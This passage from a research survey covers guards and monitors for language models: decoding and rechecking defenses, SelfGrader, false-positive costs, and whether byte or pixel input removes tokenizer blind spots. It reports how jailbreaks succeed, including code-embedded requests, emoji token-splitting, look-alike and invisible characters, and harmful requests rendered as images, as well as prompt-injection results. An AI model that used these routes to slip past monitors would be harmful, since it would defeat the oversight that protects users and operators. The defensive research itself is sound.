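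Decoding failed partly because it can hide the harm. When a request was embedded in computer code, the restatement tended to describe the program and omit its harmful content. Llama Guard blocked 94% of these requests in their original form but only 21% after decoding, which explains why its overall result got worse. The recheck reversed much of this loss and reduced attack success for every guard on both models. But it also gave the guards more harmless material to check and a second chance to flag it. InternVL3 also refused 60% of the harmless requests even without a guard.

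Two further experiments brought attack success below 40%, but with similarly high refusal rates for harmless requests. Adding a defense that paraphrases each request several times and compares the answers reduced attack success to 30%, with 84% of harmless requests refused. Rewording the decoder's instructions reduced it to 28%, with 78.5% refused. Operators may find Llama Guard with the recheck the most interesting case, because its refusal rate for harmless requests was only about 10 percentage points higher than the model's own, although nearly half of the harmful requests still got through.

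The conclusions about decoding and rechecking depend heavily on the attack that uses computer code. With that attack excluded, decoding alone significantly reduced attack success in nine of the ten guard-model pairs instead of none, and the recheck did so in two instead of eight. Each success rate is uncertain by 8 to 10 points, though a repeat with 100 new harmful requests found no significant differences. All five guards checked only the input, so a filter on the model's responses might have stopped some of the remaining attacks. The decoder made 2.2 times as many calls to the protected model as a guard alone and took 1.9 times as long.

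### Reading more than a guard's one-word verdict

A guard may also lose information when it reduces its judgment to "safe" or "unsafe". Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, instead ask the protected model to grade how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They take the probability that the model assigns to each number and calculate the average grade. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is, and the method combines the two:

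score = ½ × harmfulness + ½ × (100 − harmlessness)

It blocks requests that score above 50. A request graded 70 for harmfulness and 80 for harmlessness scores 35 + 10 = 45, so it passes, even though the harmfulness grade alone would have blocked it.

On Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of requests from six types of attack, compared with 70.1% for Llama Guard. SelfGrader's false-positive rate was 1.9%, but rose to 29.3% without the harmlessness grade. Another guard, QGuard, blocked every attack but also nearly every harmless request. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds per request, almost as long as the model itself, which took 0.86 seconds.

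SelfGrader also resisted an attack that inserts emoji to change how words split into tokens. It let through 2.2% of those requests, compared with 90.5% for Llama Guard. SelfGrader did worst on harmful requests in a range of languages, 11.8% of which passed. Like a probe, it may misread the same inputs as the model it protects. Its results are averages over separate attacks, so an attacker who can try all of them would probably succeed more often.

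### What a 1% false-positive rate means for a million requests

A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags 10,000 of every million harmless requests. Suppose the traffic also includes 1,000 harmful requests and the monitor flags 900 of them. Then only 900 of its 10,900 flags are correct, about 8%. Reviewing every flag for two minutes would take people about 363 hours. If the system instead blocked flagged requests automatically, 10,000 harmless ones would go unanswered.

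The table applies the measured rates to a million harmless requests. The first three rates come from the DecipherGuard study's 2,000 plain English instructions. SelfGrader's rate comes from a harder mix that includes math, code and requests designed to trigger mistaken refusals, so the table does not rank the methods.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
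| DecipherGuard | 1.12% | 11,200 |
| Perplexity filter | 26.75% | 267,500 |
| SelfGrader | 1.91% | 19,100 |

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. Yang and colleagues report that a filter whose threshold was meant to keep false positives on safe prompts within 1% flagged more than a quarter of the harmless instructions in their test. A false positive rate measured on one set of messages may not hold for another, so operators need to measure it on their own traffic, including any code and every language their users write in.

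## Would reading bytes or pixels remove the blind spots?

Reading bytes would remove the blind spot that comes from splitting the same text into different tokens. Reading text as pixels would remove most text that a file contains but the page doesn't show. Neither would remove the other blind spots. Bytes also usually take more computation, and images can lose small details.

### How models group bytes

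A byte model has a vocabulary of 256 values plus a few control tokens. Its tokenizer is UTF-8, as Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bolmo*, though people often call such models tokenizer-free. The main difficulty is input length. English averages a little over four bytes per token, so a model that takes one step per byte needs about four times as many steps to read a page as one that takes one step per token.

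Many byte models therefore group bytes into patches. A small network reads every byte, a large network does most of the work with one vector per patch, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start a new patch where the text becomes hard to predict. A separate small model estimates the probability p(v) that the next byte has the value v, which gives the entropy:

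H = − sum over all 256 values of p(v) × log p(v)

A patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the letters after the "M" of "Mozart" are easy to predict and can share a patch. A higher threshold produces longer patches, so the large network runs fewer steps. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so using eight-byte patches instead would cut the number of steps by 45% (1 − 4.4/8).

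H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) describe in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, needs no separate model. It transforms the vectors of each byte and the one before it, then compares their directions:

boundary score = ½ × (1 − similarity)

The similarity ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, and a score of at least 0.5 starts a new group. A similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so the bytes stay together, while a similarity of −0.2 gives a score of 0.6 and separates them. H-Net learns the transformations along with the rest of the model. The simplest version of H-Net put most boundaries at spaces, although nobody had programmed it to look for words.

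### Spelling, noise and uncommon scripts

Pagnoni and colleagues trained byte and subword models with the same amount of computation, as did Hwang and colleagues. Minixhofer and colleagues converted an existing model, Olmo 3, to bytes with less than 1% of a typical training budget. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (November 2026) similarly converted a much larger Qwen model, which takes one step per byte and uses no patches. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also left out patches but trained both byte and subword models from scratch.

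The table gives scores in percent. CUTE tests spelling and the editing of letters and words. The noisy questions test whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a passage with changes such as random capitals or missing letters.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Test | Bytes | Subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | 8 billion | CUTE | 54.1 | 27.5 |
| | | Noisy questions | 64.3 | 56.9 |
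| Hwang and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.6 billion | Noisy questions | 40.9 | 32.3 |
| | | Chinese pronouns | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| Minixhofer and colleagues | 7 billion | CUTE and a multilingual version | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| | | Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion | CUTE | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 27 billion | CUTE | 84.0 | 75.2 |
| | | Chinese exams | 83.4 | 88.1 |

The advantage on noisy text is hard to match by training on more data. Llama 3.1 trained on 16 times as much text as the eight-billion-parameter byte model, but both scored 64.3%.

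The spelling results warrant more caution. On one part of CUTE, the byte model spelled 99.9% of words correctly and the Llama 3 model 1.1%. Llama 3 spelled most of its own tokens correctly in Hiraoka and Inui's tests, so its low score on CUTE probably reflects trouble with the test's format. Minixhofer and colleagues also gave their model extra training on CUTE-style tasks. Three earlier byte models of roughly similar size scored only 47% to 49% on the same character tests, below Olmo 3, so reading bytes does not guarantee good spelling. Reasoning also narrows the gap. When Zhang and colleagues let both models reason before answering, the byte model led on CUTE by 91.2% to 89.4%.

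Converting a model to bytes can also damage its knowledge of characters. The converted Qwen model picked the Chinese character that sounds the same as a given one 57.5% of the time, down from 96.5%. A guard needs this knowledge to recognize a harmful word when someone replaces its characters with others that sound the same as the originals.

Reading bytes helps with some uncommon scripts more than others. On a 0-to-100 scale of translation quality, Pagnoni and colleagues' byte model raised the score for Georgian into English from 1.7 to 7.4 and for Bengali into English from 4.7 to 12.7, though both scores are still poor. Across 27 languages, the average rose from 12.1 to 14.0 for translation into English and from 5.9 to 6.4 for translation from English, but translation into Thai and Vietnamese got worse.

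### What the extra steps cost

Researchers disagree about whether byte models can match subword models for the same computation. Hwang and colleagues found that their byte model did slightly better, while *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) says that byte models consistently struggle to train as efficiently. The way a model groups bytes explains part of the disagreement. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a byte model and a subword model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. The subword model predicted text 4.9% better, mathematics 6.1% better and code 9.3% better. It also recalled more facts (16.5% against 7.0%), while the byte model did better on letter tasks (53.7% against 40.0%). But this byte model used fixed patches of four bytes, and Hwang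 and colleagues had found that fixed patches performed worse than learned ones.

Wang and colleagues found that byte models without patches predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models that used the same amount of computation. Running a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap between models of equal size. Much of the byte models' advantage in general prediction therefore seems to come from extra computation.

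The converted Qwen model produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original model's speed and took 6.5 times as long to process a 64-kilobyte prompt. It could also produce byte sequences that form no valid character, so Zhang and colleagues had to add software to block them.

Developers may be able to avoid some of these drawbacks. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared models with seven billion parameters on programming tasks. The byte model solved fewer ordinary tasks than the subword model (26.2% against 32.9%) but scored higher when the researchers altered the prompts (18.7% against 14.9%). A model trained mostly on compressed text did about as well as the better model in both conditions (32.9% and 19.1%). *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which builds on H-Net, reports that a byte model with 680 million parameters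 outperformed a Llama 3.2 model with 1.5 billion.

### Which blind spots bytes remove

A text has only one sequence of bytes, so nobody can retokenize a byte model's input. A model with patches still divides the text, but it computes the boundaries from the text, so a user who can send only bytes cannot choose them separately. Changing nearby words could still move the boundaries, because both methods take context into account. Even byte models without patches develop something like a tokenizer internally. Wang and colleagues found that these models' middle layers gather information at a few positions near the ends of words.

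A model that reads bytes still receives look-alike and invisible characters. A look-alike has different bytes from the letter it imitates, a zero-width space takes three bytes, and a tag character takes four. A byte model may cope better than a token model with a word that contains one of these characters, because the character can't break up a familiar token. That is only a guess, because the noise tests above did not include either kind.

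Better spelling could create a new risk, because a model that handles letters well may be able to follow more encoded requests. Wei and colleagues argued that a model can have abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have published a test of a guard that reads bytes, or of how byte models respond to harmful requests, encoded or plain.

Changing the subword method is a smaller step than switching to bytes or pixels. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found that text classifiers with Unigram tokenizers, which split a word in the most probable way, resisted small spelling changes that misled classifiers with other subword tokenizers. The classifiers with different types of tokenizer were also built on different models, so the tokenizer may not be the only reason.

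### Reading text as a picture

Software can also draw a text as a page and give the model the picture. Developers do this mainly to save tokens, because one image token can stand for several text tokens:

compression = text tokens / image tokens

A page of 1,000 text tokens that fits into 100 image tokens is compressed tenfold. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) tested its model on 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each and reports that the model could read back about 97% of the text at up to tenfold compression.

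A picture of the text contains only what the software draws. Invisible characters, white text on a white background and token boundaries all disappear, and a Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin letter it imitates, so the model receives roughly what a person sees. But programs differ in what they draw, so a picture made by one may omit something that a user sees in another. Li and colleagues found that 130 of 235 control and format characters had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file, but they warn that some of these may show up in other programs.

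As with stripping invisible characters, rendering helps only if the model receives the picture in place of the file's text.

A model that reads a page back accurately may still depend on guessing from context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) disrupted the meaning of sentences and words so that DeepSeek-OCR could not predict them from context, and its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Traditional text-recognition software, which works in separate stages, was much more robust. DeepSeek-OCR also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens. Its reliance on guessing matters most for text that context can't predict, such as an account number or a dose.

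Answering questions about long texts is harder than copying pages. *RAGOCR* (2026) describes Glyph, a system that automatically searches for the font size, layout and resolution that save the most tokens without losing accuracy. *FocusVTC* (2026) reports that Glyph scored 57.5% on a standard test of long texts at a compression of 3.0. The FocusVTC system scored 87.4% at 2.9 because it first reads a coarse page and then requests enlarged sections. Without the enlargements, the same underlying model scored 37.4%. Enlarging sections recovers much of the information lost in a small picture, as it did for the small text and objects that Vohra and Xu tested.

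Code is a harder case because one wrong symbol can change what a program does. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) found that pictures preserve the overall context of a large program well, but the model loses exact symbols at high compression. A guard that reads code this way might recognize what a program is for and still miss a small but dangerous change.

### The same words carry less weight in a picture

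Models also treat text differently when it arrives as an image, even if they can read it perfectly. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image. Every model favored the text, by a factor of 2 to 300, although all six nearly always followed an image instruction when it was the only one.

The researchers turned this into a defense against prompt injection by converting all untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, into images. For each of the ten models they tested, attacks succeeded less often on at least one of two benchmarks. In a test that planted instructions in documents, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When attackers adapted to the defense, they still succeeded 17.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini,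 compared with 100% when the documents were plain text.

The defense's effect on performance depended on the task. Success rates in customer-service tasks stayed within about two percentage points, but two of three models' success rates on programming problems fell by 9 to 10 points. The defense also doesn't stop attacks that arrive as images. It may weaken as developers train models to follow instructions in images, because further training on harmless image instructions made it less effective.

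Refusals can also weaken when the input is a picture. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three models a written safety reminder along with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Request as text | Request in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3 | 39.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0 | 21.0 |

The loss varies between models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), ten models refused between 61% and 100% of harmful texts in pictures when the accompanying question was neutral. Rendering therefore suits material that a model should only read, such as a web page, but is a poor choice for the user's own request, which the model may need to refuse.

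### Should a monitor read differently from the model?

Using a different representation may help because a weakness in one need not affect another. A text guard does not receive the token boundaries of a retokenized prompt, and a guard that reads a rendered page can catch writing that text extraction scrambles. An operator can also compare two representations and flag a document if software extracts a sentence that the rendered page doesn't show, even without knowing what the sentence is for.

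The argument against using a monitor that reads bytes or pixels is that an attacker needs only one thing that the model can read and the monitor cannot, and any difference between their representations might provide it. A monitor with the same representation as the model at least starts from the same information. Methods are also easier to share between models whose tokens match. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) transfers a safety signal that depends on the probabilities of certain tokens. Another model's vocabulary may split one of those tokens into several, or map "danger" and "dangerous" to the same token, so the method has to correct for both.

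The benefit of a monitor with a different input representation from the model's depends largely on whether it replaces a monitor that shares the model's representation or runs alongside it. Suppose a model can read 100 disguised requests. A monitor with the same representation misses 10 of them, and one with a different representation misses 20, including 5 that the first also misses. Replacing the first monitor with the second doubles the number of missed requests from 10 to 20. Running both lowers it to 5 but adds false alarms.

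No published safety evaluation seems to have tested either argument directly by changing only the monitor's representation and keeping the protected model the same. The closest is *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models moderated Chinese posts before and after the researchers altered the shapes of some characters. Models that accept images also received the posts as pictures. In a separate check, people identified 99.1% of the altered characters. Across text and pictures together, the alterations raised the miss rate for harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 4.7. Substituting symbols from other scripts was especially damaging in text, so pictures might help there, but Wang and colleagues caution that images can introduce their own reading errors. The test also had no protected model, so it cannot show whether text and image monitors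 would each have caught what the other missed.

Evidence from outside safety research suggests that no single representation is best. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) cites a comparison of small models trained from scratch in which none of the three representations (tokens, bytes and pixels) performed best on every task. It also cites three studies in which the same content led to different answers when presented as text than when presented as pixels.

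Olmo 3 and its byte version would allow a more direct test. Minixhofer and colleagues also continued training the original Olmo 3 on the data they used for the conversion, so the two models differ mainly in how they read text. Researchers could train a guard from each, then compare which plain, misspelled and disguised harmful requests each guard misses and how often it flags matched harmless ones. If the guards missed different requests at the same false-positive rate, that would support using both.
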